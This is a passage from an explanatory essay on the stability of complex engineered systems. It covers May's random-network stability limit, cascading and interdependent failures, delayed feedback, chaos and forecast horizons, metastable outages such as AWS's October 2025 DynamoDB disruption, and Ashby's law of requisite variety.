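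Montanari and colleagues have since worked out when this can happen. In a symmetrical network with equal two-way links, each component needs at least two state variables, as a generator has. If each has only one, unequal settings can't make the network more stable than the best equal ones do. Many real networks have links that are stronger in one direction than the other. In simulations of such networks with a mix of short and long links, about a quarter of small random changes to the damping improved stability, a surprisingly high share. In some one-way rings, nearly all did. But in the paper's two-oscillator examples, large enough differences always made the system unstable.

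With equal damping, each pattern of swinging fades separately, and the grid recovers only as fast as the slowest one. Unequal damping mixes the patterns, which can make the slowest one fade faster. The extra terms that make the engineer's shortcut fail can therefore make the grid steadier and easier to control, even though they make it harder to analyse.

### When variety hurts and when it protects

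Designers often mix unlike parts on purpose. Alderson and Doyle give the example of a feedback system that combines a powerful but inaccurate actuator with a precise sensor. The system can have nearly the actuator's power and the sensor's precision, and it costs much less than building an actuator that has both.

Partial overlap between components can also make a system more robust. In *Degeneracy*, Whitacre (2010) discusses components that do the same job under some conditions but different jobs under others. Suppose one machine in a workshop can cut or drill and another can drill or polish. If polishing falls behind, the second machine can switch to it while the first takes over the drilling, so spare cutting capacity helps with polishing. A spare machine that can only cut would not help. Whitacre's evidence comes mainly from biology and simulations. He notes that planners usually avoid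 such overlaps because they want cause and effect to be easy to follow, which is another trade-off between robustness and predictability.

Variety protects a system from a disturbance only if the components differ in how the disturbance affects them. A gas heater is a good backup for an electric one in a power cut, but not when the thermostat they share breaks. Writing a program in another language may prevent a failure caused by a faulty compiler, but it did not prevent the mistake about circles. To get this protection, engineers have to work out what could stop all the components at once, and then make the components differ in that respect.

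Variety among components does the most harm when it accumulates by accident, because it adds models, interfaces and response times whether or not it removes any shared cause of failure. Even well-chosen variety usually makes the exact course of events harder to predict. It may still be worth having if it makes a disaster less likely, which for a rocket or a power grid usually matters more than predicting exactly what will happen.

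## How interactions cause instability and cascading failure

Components can fail together because they share a weakness, as Ariane 5's two guidance units did. They can also cause one another to fail through the links between them. Even when every component works properly, together they may amplify a small disturbance until the whole system leaves its normal state. A single broken component may also overload or disable others in a cascade.

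### How many links a system can stand

In 1972, Robert May used a short calculation about randomly connected systems to challenge the belief, then held by most ecologists, that ecosystems with more species were more stable. As Allesina and Tang (2011) point out in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, this kind of mathematics is not specific to ecology, so it can also be tried on machines.

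The calculation starts with a component that settles down on its own. Let x be its distance from its normal value, and choose the unit of time so that dx/dt = −x. Each unit of time then removes about 63% of whatever disturbance is left. Now link it to a second component, whose distance from normal is y:

dx/dt = −x + ay

dy/dt = −y + bx

If a and b are both 0.5 and the two components start equally far from normal, each one's push cancels half of the other's recovery, and the disturbance fades half as fast. If a and b are both 1.2, the push is stronger than the recovery and the disturbance grows, even though either component would settle alone. If a is 1.2 and b is −1.2, the components swing back and forth, and the swings die away as fast as a lone component's disturbance would.

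May's system has n such components. Each possible influence of one component on another exists with probability C, so C is the interaction density, with the two directions of a link counted separately. The strengths are random numbers with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Suppose every component is about one unit away from normal. Each then receives about nC pushes of typical size σ, some upward and some downward. These partly cancel, so their sum is typically about σ√(nC), which is much less than σnC. The component's own recovery has a strength of 1, so the disturbance should die away if

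σ√(nC) < 1

and grow if σ√(nC) is greater than 1.

Random matrix theory makes this rough argument precise for large systems. Any disturbance is a mixture of patterns, each of which grows or shrinks at its own rate. Each pattern can be plotted as a point, with its growth rate on the horizontal axis and its speed of oscillation on the vertical axis. *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023) relates May's result to the circular law. Under this law, the interactions in a fully linked random system spread the points evenly over a disc of radius σ√n. If only a share C of the links exist, the variance of the strengths falls from σ² to Cσ², as *Complex systems in Ecology* (2022) explains, and the radius becomes σ√(nC). The components' own recovery moves the disc one unit to the left. The system is stable if the whole disc then lies to the left of zero, which requires a radius below 1.

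With 100 components and σ = 0.2, the limit is a density of C = 0.25. At a density of 0.16, σ√(nC) is 0.8 and the slowest pattern to decay shrinks as e^(−0.2t). At a density of 0.36, σ√(nC) is 1.2 and the fastest-growing pattern grows as e^(0.2t).

Rearranging the formula gives nC < 1/σ². Since nC is the number of components that affect any given component, each one can have up to 25 inputs when σ is 0.2, whether the system has a hundred components or ten thousand. Halving the strength of the links allows four times as many inputs. Growth therefore makes May's system unstable only if it brings more inputs per component and the links do not weaken enough to compensate.

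Allesina and Tang checked the limit by generating 1,000 random systems at each size. With σ = 0.2 and C = 0.25, at least half were stable up to a size of 109, close to the predicted 100. They also paired the signs of the interactions in different ways without changing their typical strength.

| Effects of two linked components on each other | Condition for stability | Largest stable n, predicted | Largest stable n, simulated |
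|---|---|---|---|
| Signs unrelated | σ√(nC) < 1 | 100 | 109 |
| Always opposite signs | σ√(nC) < 2.75 | 757 | 745 |
| Always the same sign | σ√(nC) < 0.61 | 37 | 41 |

The two-component example shows why the signs matter so much. If the signs are opposite, a disturbance in one component comes back as a correction, just as a warm room makes a thermostat cut the heat. If they match, it comes back as a further push in the same direction. The limit is lowest, at about 26 components, when every influence is positive, because the pushes then add up without cancelling.

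### Beyond the limit

May's calculation covers small disturbances around a single *equilibrium*, a state that persists as long as nothing disturbs it. It does not show where an unstable system goes after leaving that state. Real components cannot move away from equilibrium indefinitely, because a valve can open only so far and an amplifier has a maximum output.

In *Chaos in random neural networks*, Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers (1988) found that very large random networks of nonlinear components switch from rest to chaos when the interactions between components reach a critical strength. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until the system's later behavior becomes unpredictable.

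Pazó (2024) describes their model more fully in *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network*. Each component settles down if left alone, and its output levels off as its input grows. The interaction strength, g, corresponds to σ√n in May's formula, and its critical value is again 1. When g is just above 1, the system is chaotic, but small errors grow slowly, at a rate of about (g − 1)²/2. At g = 1.1, an error takes about 200 units of time to become 2.7 times as large.

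Even a network that passes May's test can be chaotic. Pazó made the components react disproportionately to medium-sized signals. For one such response, a stable rest state and chaos were both possible when the link strength g was between about 0.87 and 1. In a simulation of 4,000 components at g = 0.92, the network returned to rest if it started close enough to rest, and otherwise kept fluctuating chaotically. An engineer who slowly strengthened the links in such a network would see nothing unusual until g reached 1, when strong chaos would begin suddenly, and weakening the links slightly would not end it.

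In *Nonlinear Analogue of the May-Wigner Instability Transition*, Fyodorov and Khoruzhenko (2015) counted the equilibria of a random nonlinear system with n components. With m = 1/(σ√n), the average number is 1 if m is above 1. If m is below 1 and the two directions of each link are unrelated, it is about

√2 × e^(nΣ), where Σ = ½(m² − 1) − ln m

When the interactions are 25% stronger than the limit, m is 0.8 and Σ is about 0.043. That gives roughly 100 equilibria for 100 components and 8 × 10¹⁸ for 1,000 components.

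The system could come to rest at hardly any of these equilibria. Ben Arous, Fyodorov and Khoruzhenko (2020), in *Counting equilibria of large complex systems by instability index*, found that just past the limit all the equilibria are typically unstable, so the system may never settle. The exception is a system that always moves "downhill", like a ball rolling on a landscape. As the interactions get stronger still, the average number of stable equilibria usually becomes enormous too, though they remain a tiny share of the total. It may then be hard to forecast which one the system will settle in, because that can depend on exactly where it started.

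*On the relationship between equilibria and dynamics in large, random neuronal networks*, by Yang, La Camera and Mongillo (2025), describes a chaotic network whose equilibria were all unstable and crowded into a small region of its possible states. The network's motion stayed inside that region, so although its exact path would be impossible to predict for long, one could still predict roughly where it would remain, as with Weaver's millions of billiard balls.

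### Engineers do not connect parts at random

All of these results come from random networks, but engineers don't choose a power grid's connections at random. Alderson and Doyle argue that models of random networks are misleading about engineered systems because they leave out function and design. Their main example is a popular model of the Internet as a random network with a few highly connected hubs, which implies that attackers could break the Internet by removing the hubs.

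They object that a router can process only a limited amount of data per second, so it can have a few fast connections or many slow ones. Any router with very many connections must therefore be near the edge of the network, where it collects traffic from slow users. Losing it would cut off those users but leave the core intact. The random model puts the hubs in the middle, where they would slow down all the traffic even without an attack. Two networks can thus have the same numbers of connections per router but very different weak points.

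Alderson and Doyle's objection also applies to May's model, which they do not discuss. Suppose 100 components are in a line, and each affects every component after it and none before it. Half of all possible influences exist, so with σ = 0.2, σ√(nC) is about 1.4, well past the limit. Yet this system is stable however strong its links are. No other component affects the first, and it settles down. Only the first affects the second, and that influence dies away, so the second settles too, and so on down the line. A disturbance may still grow a great deal on its way to the last component before it fades.

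However, organising the links between components does not always make a system more stable. When Allesina and Tang arranged their opposite-sign links like those of real food webs, the largest stable system shrank from 745 components to 649 under one scheme and 295 under another. An arrangement protects a system only if it happens to promote stability or someone chose it for that purpose.

So May's formula cannot give the density at which a particular grid or data centre will become unstable. Engineers need to know the actual links and their strengths to work that out. Fyodorov and Khoruzhenko likewise expect their own "toy model" to be of little use for describing real ecosystems quantitatively.

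May's limit still matters for systems that nobody coordinates. Designers can exceed the limit by arranging the links carefully, but the system then depends on that arrangement, which may not last. Punzo and colleagues argue that engineered systems evolve with their surroundings and drift away from their original design. In a coalition of systems, such as a stock market, each owner adds links for their own reasons. These links are not random, but nobody chose them to keep the whole system stable. As they become more numerous and stronger, it gets riskier to assume that the system will stay stable by luck.

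### How one failure leads to others

Instability of this kind can occur without any component breaking. A cascade starts with at least one that breaks, overloads or shuts down. The simplest way to analyse it is a *branching model*, in which each failure directly causes λ others on average. The first failure causes λ more, those cause λ² between them, and so on. The expected total, including the first failure, is

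1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ)

provided that λ is below 1. If λ is above 1, there is a real chance that the cascade will continue until it runs out of components.

The average is only part of the story. If each failure has many small, independent chances of causing another, one can also work out how much cascades vary:

| λ | Expected number of failures | Standard deviation | Cascades that stop at the first failure |
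|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 61% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 41% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 995 | 37% |

As λ approaches 1, the average cascade size becomes a poor guide to the size of any single cascade. At 0.99, more than a third of cascades stop at the first failure, while about one in sixty involves more than a thousand failures. The average also becomes harder to estimate. An engineer who knows only that λ is between 0.91 and 0.99 can narrow the average only to between 11 and 100 failures.

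When λ is exactly 1, the chance that a cascade reaches at least s failures is roughly 0.8/√s for large s. This is a *power law*, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. A cascade of at least 10,000 failures is therefore about one-tenth as likely as one of at least 100. Someone who has seen many small cascades and no large ones might easily conclude that large ones are impossible.

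The branching model treats λ as fixed, but in a real system λ changes with the weather, the time of day and the failures that have already happened.

### Load that moves elsewhere

In a power grid, λ depends heavily on spare capacity. When a power line disconnects, its electricity shifts to other lines. Suppose ten identical lines share a load equally and each can carry 100 units. If each carries 80 and one fails, the other nine carry about 89 each and the grid keeps working. If each carries 85, the grid can survive losing one line but not two, since the remaining eight would carry about 106 each. If each carries 92, losing one line overloads all the others.

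In normal operation these three cases look much alike, because every line is below its limit. But raising the load by only 15%, from 80 to 92, turns a harmless fault into a total failure. The higher load also leaves less of the grid's capacity idle, so operators have a reason to allow it.

Real lines do not share load equally, so they tend to fail one after another. *Sandpile cascades on interacting tree-like networks* (2010) uses a simple model of this process in which each component has a load limit. A component that exceeds its limit sheds its load onto its neighbours, and any neighbours pushed over their own limits shed theirs in the next step. The researchers approximate these cascades with a branching model that distinguishes several types of failure.

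They call their model a toy that does not fully capture how grids are built or behave. For example, electricity can shift to distant lines as well as neighbouring ones. Grids can also fail in ways other than overloading, as in the 2025 Iberian blackout, where rising voltage played a central part.

### Networks that depend on each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) modelled such a pair of networks in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*. Each node in one network depends on a single node in the other, and vice versa. To work, a node needs its partner to be working and also needs a connection to the main cluster of its own network. A cascade then goes as follows:

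1. Some nodes in the first network fail, and so do their partners in the second.
2. These losses cut other nodes in the first network off from its main cluster, so they and their partners fail too.
3. The new losses cut off nodes in the second network, whose partners in the first then fail.
4. The process continues until a round causes no more failures.

Suppose the links are random and each node has k of them on average. A single network keeps a main cluster if more than 1/k of its nodes survive the initial damage. A pair of networks needs more than 2.4554/k. With an average of four links per node, a single network can lose up to 75% of its nodes, while the pair can lose only about 39%.

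The pair also collapses more suddenly. In a single network, the main cluster gradually shrinks to nothing as the damage approaches the limit. In the pair, the main cluster still contains about 31% of the nodes just before the limit, then disappears entirely. In finite networks, damage close to the limit destroys some pairs and spares others, so the amount of damage alone does not determine the outcome. The range of damage where this happens narrows as the networks get larger.

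Buldyrev and colleagues also found that highly connected hubs help a single network survive random failures but make a pair of interdependent networks more vulnerable. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other, and that node is easily cut off. For the same average number of links, a network with hubs also has more of these poorly connected nodes. A later article with the same title, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), gives an example in which the failure of one power station spreads through computer servers to other stations and blacks out more than half of the system.

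The assumption that a node always fails when its partner does is harsh. A control centre with batteries can keep running through a power cut, and staff may be able to run a power station by hand. Alderson and Doyle's objection also applies to the random pairing, since a sensible engineer would avoid making an important hub depend on a single weakly connected node. The thresholds of 39% and 75% are best read as a comparison between two idealised designs, not as estimates of how much damage a real grid could take.

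Unlike this kind of dependence, a connection between two power grids can help prevent failures as well as spread them. In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, Brummitt and colleagues (2011) applied the load-shedding model to pairs of networks, including real power grids. Some interconnection made large cascades less likely in an individual network because the network could pass excess load to its neighbour. Too much made them more likely again, because the extra connections gave the neighbour's cascades more paths into the network and added capacity, so the system held more load to feed a large cascade.

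The best number of connections also depends on whose blackouts one is trying to prevent. Brummitt and colleagues found that networks that suppress their own large cascades can amplify large cascades across the whole system. Grid operators who each act for their own customers might therefore build more connections than is best for everyone.

The two models differ on whether connecting networks is dangerous because they describe different kinds of link. In Buldyrev and colleagues' model, a link between networks can only pass on a failure, while in Brummitt and colleagues' model it can also take load away from an overloaded component. A cable between two power grids may do both at different times, so counting connections is not enough to tell whether a new one will make the system safer.

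### What blackout records can show

Researchers could in principle test these models against records of past blackouts. If a grid operates with λ close to 1, the sizes of its blackouts should roughly follow a power law, with far more very large blackouts than if the sizes followed a bell curve.

Finding this pattern would not be conclusive, however. Alderson and Doyle point out that we should expect power laws in any process with very high variability, and that some common ways of plotting data make them appear where none exist. They also argue that careful design can produce high variability. A grid that engineers had protected well against ordinary faults might have mostly small blackouts and a few enormous ones, the same pattern we would expect from a badly overloaded grid.

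Recent research has not closed the gap between models and real systems. In their introduction to five articles in *Perspectives on Robustness and Resilience of Complex Networks*, Proverbio and Boccaletti (2026) write that the field still lacks common terms and that real-world application is still developing. Most of the articles rely on simulations or other computational models. One, for example, is about making a group of wind power plants robust to uncertain winds and to attacks on their communications.

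Logs of individual failures would allow a more direct test than blackout sizes do. Engineers could sort the failures in each cascade into successive rounds, then estimate λ by dividing the number of failures in each round by the number in the round before. They would need separate estimates for light and heavy loads, because a yearly average could hide a few dangerous hours. Those hours also have the least data, and operators keep changing the grid by adding lines and generators while the records accumulate.

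## How feedback, delay and chaos limit forecasts

In the random networks of the previous section, each component responds immediately to the others. Real controllers act on out-of-date measurements, like the thermostat whose buried sensor lagged the room temperature by ten minutes. If the delay is long enough, the corrections drive the system away from its goal, even with only one controller and one quantity to control.

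### Corrections that arrive late

Let x be the distance from a goal, such as how far a room is above its target temperature. A controller pushes x towards zero at a speed proportional to the value it measured τ seconds earlier:

x′(t) = −k·x(t − τ)

The number k is the correction rate. With no delay, x shrinks smoothly to zero however large k is. If the delay is long, the controller is still reacting to old readings when x reaches zero, so it pushes x past zero.

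Suppose k is 1 per second and x has been at 1 for some time when the controller starts. With a delay of 1.0 second, x reaches zero after one second and keeps falling for another, to −0.5. The swings then shrink, each full swing about 22% as large as the one before. With a delay of 1.6 seconds, x falls to −1.1, further from the goal than it started. Later swings grow by about 5% each, so they double roughly every minute and a half.

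At the limit between shrinking and growing swings, x swings at a constant size, so x = cos(ωt) for some ω. Its rate of change, −ω sin(ωt), must equal the delayed correction, −k cos(ωt − ωτ). As the delay τ increases, the two first match when ω = k and ωτ = π/2, which turns the cosine into a sine. The limit is therefore kτ = π/2, about 1.57. At this limit, one full swing takes 2π/k, which is four times the delay.

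Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, describes a second threshold, below which x returns without overshooting at all:

| kτ | What x does |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.37 (1/e) | Returns smoothly to zero |
| 0.37 to 1.57 | Swings, and the swings die away |
| Above 1.57 | Swings, and the swings grow |

A stronger correction can therefore take longer to eliminate an error. With a one-second delay, cutting the correction strength k from 1 to 0.37 removes the overshoot and makes the error eventually fade about three times as fast.

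In this equation, unstable swings grow forever, but real responses have a maximum strength. Noronha, Kaneko and Fujimoto (*Delayed control driven oscillations in plant roots*, 2026) studied the same loop in roots, which correct their direction about two hours after sensing that it is wrong. When the researchers limited the strength of the response in simulations, the swings settled at a constant size, and each full swing still took about four times as long as the delay. With a very large k, their main model became chaotic.

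Many loops contain a mixture of delays. *Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops* (2009) proves that if a linear negative feedback loop is stable with one fixed delay, it is also stable with a spread of delays that has the same average. An engineer who knows only the average delay can therefore treat it as a single fixed delay to get a cautious estimate of stability.

### A line of cars

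Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the car in front. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) reviews theory and road tests of how such cars behave in a line. In one simple model, a car takes a response time τ to adjust its speed and is set to stay T seconds behind the car in front. If the car in front drives steadily, the follower settles to a steady speed whatever the values of τ and T. But a long line of such cars damps a disturbance only if T is at least twice τ. With a gap of 1.8 seconds, for example, the response time can be at most 0.9 seconds.

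In one test, five cars from four manufacturers amplified disturbances. Their measured reaction times ranged from 1.7 to 2.5 seconds, though these are not quite the same quantity as τ in the model. In another test, a speed change of 6 mph at the front of an eight-car line grew to 19 mph, or about 18% per car if it grew evenly. The last car slowed below the minimum speed for its cruise control.

Korbmacher and colleagues conclude that current commercial systems amplify disturbances because manufacturers prioritize smooth driving for the individual customer. *SSP-DMGTimeNet* (2026), which presents a learned forecaster for lines of cars, claims only that some production systems amplify them. Longer gaps between cars help reduce disturbances. On a circular track with 21 cars, switching one car to automatic control with a long gap largely smoothed out the stop-and-go waves that human drivers had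 created.

The problem appears only when several cars follow one another, and it gets worse as the line gets longer, so a test of one car behind a steady leader would not reveal it.

### How far ahead a forecast can reach

A steady oscillation is easy to forecast once someone has measured its period, but in a chaotic system small errors keep growing. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, measure this growth with the *Lyapunov exponent*, λ, the average rate at which a very small difference between two starting states grows over a long time. If the initial difference is δ₀, then after a time t it is about

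δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt)

A system whose motion stays within bounds is chaotic if λ is positive. Suppose a forecast is useful until its error reaches Δ. Setting δ(T) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the forecast horizon:

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀)

Measuring the starting state 1,000 times more precisely adds ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, to the forecast horizon. Another thousandfold improvement adds the same amount. A clock's error, by contrast, grows steadily, so a clock that is 1,000 times more accurate stays within a given tolerance 1,000 times as long.

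Chaos of this kind can arise from a rule as simple as repeatedly replacing a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). On average an error doubles at every step, so λ is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the starting value is accurate to one part in a million and the tolerated error is 0.1, the forecast lasts about 17 steps. Accuracy of one part in a billion extends it to about 27.

Averages are much easier to forecast. For almost any starting value, the long-run average of x is 0.5, and x is below 0.25 a third of the time. These forecasts don't get worse with time or require an accurate starting value. The Lyapunov exponent is also a long-run average, and Boffetta and colleagues note that it is usually the same for almost every starting state. An engineer can therefore know quite precisely how fast forecasts will fail without being able to make a long one.

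The formula for T is only a rough guide. Errors grow faster in some states than in others, and large errors may grow at a different rate from tiny ones. According to *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem*, the exponent may be irrelevant when the initial error is not very small, as is common in prediction experiments. The formula also assumes the forecaster knows the system's equations exactly. If the equations are wrong, a forecast can fail well before T.

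### What learned models add

A model trained on data can improve a forecast by estimating the starting state more accurately or by matching the system's behaviour more closely. It cannot change λ, the rate at which small errors grow, because λ is a property of the system. The next thousandfold gain in precision therefore still extends the forecast by only 6.9/λ.

Much of the gain from learned models so far is in speed. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) reviews learned models used in *digital twins*, computer models that are kept up to date with sensor data and guide decisions about a real system. Learned models can replace slow physical simulations, combine readings from different kinds of sensor, and propose decisions directly. A fast replacement also makes it practical to run many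 forecasts from slightly different starting states and see when they diverge.

Chen and colleagues object that developers usually judge such models by their accuracy on stored data, not by whether they improve the decisions based on them. Accuracy and usefulness can differ greatly in a feedback loop, because each decision changes the data the model receives next.

Prior knowledge of how the system works still helps. SSP-DMGTimeNet builds physical constraints into its training. In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) got good predictions of how overloaded computer services recover by starting with a theoretical model and adjusting its parameters to fit short simulation runs. A purely theoretical model did poorly, and so did a model learned from simulation records without any built-in structure.

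### Damping and its limits

Engineers try to design systems that avoid chaos. They add friction, limit how far and how fast parts can move, and keep correction rates well below the point where swings begin to grow. If this works, λ is negative, so errors in the starting state shrink and the formula for the horizon no longer applies. A forecast of where the system will settle can then be good even if the first measurements were poor.

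Chaos has appeared in engineered devices. In 1927, Balthasar van der Pol and Jan van der Mark at Philips heard irregular noise from a neon lamp circuit. Later researchers took this to be an early observation of chaos. Noronha and colleagues point to the Ikeda model, a delayed feedback equation from physics that also becomes chaotic. These systems are small, so they are weak evidence that power grids or data centres often become chaotic.

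More commonly, damping works only under the conditions the designers considered. Cruise control damps one car's response but not a disturbance that passes down a line of cars. Damping that works for small disturbances may also fail for large ones, and in computer services a large disturbance can start a feedback loop that keeps going by itself.

### Outages that outlast their cause

In *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named a pattern they had observed in large computer services. In a *metastable failure*, a temporary problem, the trigger, overloads a service, and a feedback loop sustains the overload after the trigger has gone.

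The loop often consists of retries. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Interference from other work cuts its capacity to 600. Some requests take too long, so users' programs send them again, which doubles the load to 1,400. When capacity returns to 1,000, the load is still 1,400, so requests keep timing out and programs keep resending them.

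Before the trigger, such a service is in what Bronson and colleagues call a *vulnerable* state. It works normally but cannot recover by itself from a large enough overload. Operators often choose this state because it is cheaper. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a database can answer 300 requests a second. Adding a cache, which stores recent answers and can handle 90% of requests, raises the capacity to 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times what it can handle.

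Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, and most of the failures with a reported length lasted several hours. At least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) over a decade fit the pattern. These counts are approximate because some reports lacked detail and the researchers had to use their judgement. They also include only outages serious enough for a company to publish a report.

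Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that overload is a symptom of combining components that each restore order on their own but can disturb one another. They simulated a server that can process 35 requests per step and receives 30 new ones, while a second component repeats any unanswered request every four steps. If 100 requests are waiting, repeats add 25 per step and the load rises to 55 per step. The server then spends much of its capacity on requests it has already answered. Either waiting longer after each failed attempt or handling new requests before repeats prevents the collapse.

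Their account also covers failures without overload, such as one at a large gaming company where a program that managed servers kept raising and lowering the number of active servers.

Bronson and colleagues wrote that these failures are much easier to explain afterwards than to predict. Researchers have since found ways to predict some of them. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) simulated a server that could handle 10 requests a second and normally received 5. Users' programs gave up on a request after 5 seconds and retried up to five times. After a ten-minute surge to 15 requests a second, the server recovered if its queue was limited to 35 requests, but stayed overloaded for the remaining half-hour of the simulation if the limit was 150.

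The time needed to clear the queue explains much of the difference. A full queue of 150 requests takes 15 seconds to clear, so the server answers only after the sender has given up. A queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds, so every request in it gets an answer in time. Here the service is fragile because of the longer queue, which an engineer might add to make it more robust.

Alvaro and colleagues can calculate in milliseconds where such tipping points lie, and then estimate the average recovery time. They report that models with at most three servers and queues reproduce many of the problems they studied at a large cloud company. The calculations again improve forecasts of averages and risks, but they do not predict when a trigger will occur or how a particular outage will unfold.

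Brooker (2021) objected that Bronson and colleagues' paper exaggerates how new the idea is, because similar failures are well known in control engineering and operations research. The objection seems fair, but knowing the general pattern did not prevent a major outage at AWS four years later.

### Amazon's outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, AWS's data centres in Northern Virginia lost contact with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. The messaging service Signal stopped working for hours, according to Heise's *AWS Outage* (2025).

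AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the trigger of the outage to a delay. Several copies of a program update DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the Internet's address book. Each copy checks that its plan for the entries is newer than the last one applied, then starts to apply it. One copy ran so slowly that its check was out of date by the time it reached the main entry, and it replaced a newer plan with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old plan in a routine clean-up, which left the entry empty, and none of the copies could repair it.

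The problem began at 11:48 PM. Engineers had restored DNS by 2:25 AM, but EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines, did not return to normal until 1:50 PM, more than eleven hours later.

EC2's management system needs a temporary lease on each physical server before it can start new virtual machines there, and it relies on the DynamoDB database to renew the lease. Many leases ran out during the database failure. When DynamoDB returned, the system tried to renew them, but there were so many that attempts timed out. Each failed attempt added more work to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and says it had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 AM engineers began limiting new work and restarting some of the management machines, which cleared the queue. By 5:28 AM every server had a lease.

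Only part of the eleven hours fits the definition of a metastable failure. After 5:28 AM, engineers were mainly working through a backlog of network settings and gradually lifting the limits they had imposed. But the backlog started a second feedback loop. New machines came into service before their network settings arrived, so automatic health checks sometimes failed even when the equipment was healthy. The system repeatedly removed this equipment and put it back. The added load slowed the health checks, which caused the system to remove still more capacity. Engineers broke the loop at 9:36 AM by turning off the automatic removal.

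Someone who knew how many leases might expire together, how long each took to renew and when attempts timed out could probably have foreseen the collapse, though nobody could have forecast the exact sequence of events that night. AWS has said it will add tests of lease recovery and limit incoming work based on queue length.

### When yesterday's model goes out of date

All these forecasts depend on the system itself staying the same. In the delayed loop with k = 1, wear that slows a valve's response from 1.0 to 1.6 seconds makes the swings grow instead of shrink. A forecast based on the original delay would then wrongly predict that the system is stable, even though its design hasn't changed.

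A change in how a system is used can have the same effect. Alvaro and colleagues simulated a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5. After a surge, its queue was still full ten minutes later. When they cut arrivals to 8 a second, the server recovered quickly. A service whose traffic grows from 8 to 9.5 requests a second over a year could therefore lose its ability to recover from a surge, even if its software never changes.

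Upgrades are easier to notice, at least when one organisation controls the whole system. Sommerville and colleagues point out that in a coalition such as a stock market, each owner may change its system without consulting the others, replace it completely or go out of business. The researchers therefore want models that update themselves with live data from the real system, and digital twins are an attempt to build such models. Chen and colleagues say that these models need continual checks for *drift*, a growing mismatch between model and system, and sometimes need retraining.

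Live data can reveal some changes sooner than others. In the example of the growing service, the rise in traffic would show up immediately, but the queue's failure to empty after a surge might not show up until the next surge.

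## What a controller can and cannot achieve

A thermostat can keep a house warm without a weather forecast, but even a perfectly programmed controller has limits. It may have too few responses, or act on too few parts of the system. A correction that reduces the effect of slow disturbances may increase the effect of fast ones.

### Enough different responses

Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, the number of responses a controller has limits what it can achieve. A table can represent the problem, with a row for each disturbance, a column for each response and an outcome in each cell. The disturbance determines the row, and the controller, which knows the row, picks the column. Ashby assumed that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so a controller that always gave the same response would get a different outcome for every disturbance.

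Suppose a table has a row for each of eight disturbances and a column for each of two responses, and each cell shows the resulting outcome. If no outcome appears more than once in a column, the controller can bring at most two of the eight disturbances to the same outcome. At least 8/2 = 4 different outcomes therefore remain, however well it chooses. Four responses could reduce this to two outcomes, and eight could reduce it to one. Even eight responses may not be enough, because the desired outcome might not appear in every row.

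The law takes a simpler form in bits, where each bit doubles the number of possibilities:

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

Here that is 3 − 1 = 2 bits, or four outcomes. A controller is also limited by what it can detect. A heater with eight settings is no better than one with two if its sensor can only distinguish "cold" from "warm", because a fixed rule then uses only two of the settings.

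An ordinary thermostat has only two responses, on and off, yet it copes with all kinds of weather. This is consistent with the law of requisite variety because the thermostat can respond repeatedly. If it can switch once a minute, it has 2⁶⁰ possible sequences of responses in an hour, about a billion billion. It also only has to keep the temperature within a range, so many outcomes are acceptable.

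Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law "a limited tautology" and warns that treating it as an empirical truth can make designers miss options. Ashby himself wrote that the law owes nothing to experiment. A designer counting responses might miss insulation, for example. If insulation reduces the eight disturbances to four distinct effects, two responses can leave as few as two outcomes without any change to the controller.

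### Responses at the right scale

A controller can have enough responses in total and still be unable to coordinate them. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2022) extends Ashby's law to cover this case. One of its examples is two rooms, each with a thermostat. Suppose each room needs heat half the time. The rooms may need heat independently of each other or always at the same time.

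| | Scale 1: information in the whole pair | Scale 2: information the two share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Always the same | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The controller needs at least as much information as its environment at every scale. If the rooms' needs are independent but the thermostats are wired to switch together, the controller has too little information at scale 1. If the rooms always need heat together but the thermostats switch independently, it has too little at scale 2. Only the first mismatch violates Ashby's original law, because in the second case the controller has more total variety than it needs.

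Both rows of the table add up to 2 bits. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam prove a general *sum rule*, under which the total across all scales equals the sum of the information in each component taken separately. For components with fixed individual behaviour, more coordination therefore means less independence. If everyone in a seven-person hierarchy copies the leader, the group can act together on a large scale, but its behaviour is no more varied than one person's. Giving the lower ranks some freedom shifts variety from the large scale to the small.

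Generators in a power grid have to adjust together to correct the frequency they share, but separately to correct local voltages. Giving each component more settings increases the total variety available for both kinds of response. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam stress that their test can only rule controllers out, because a controller with enough variety at every scale may still respond incorrectly.

### How many inputs a network needs

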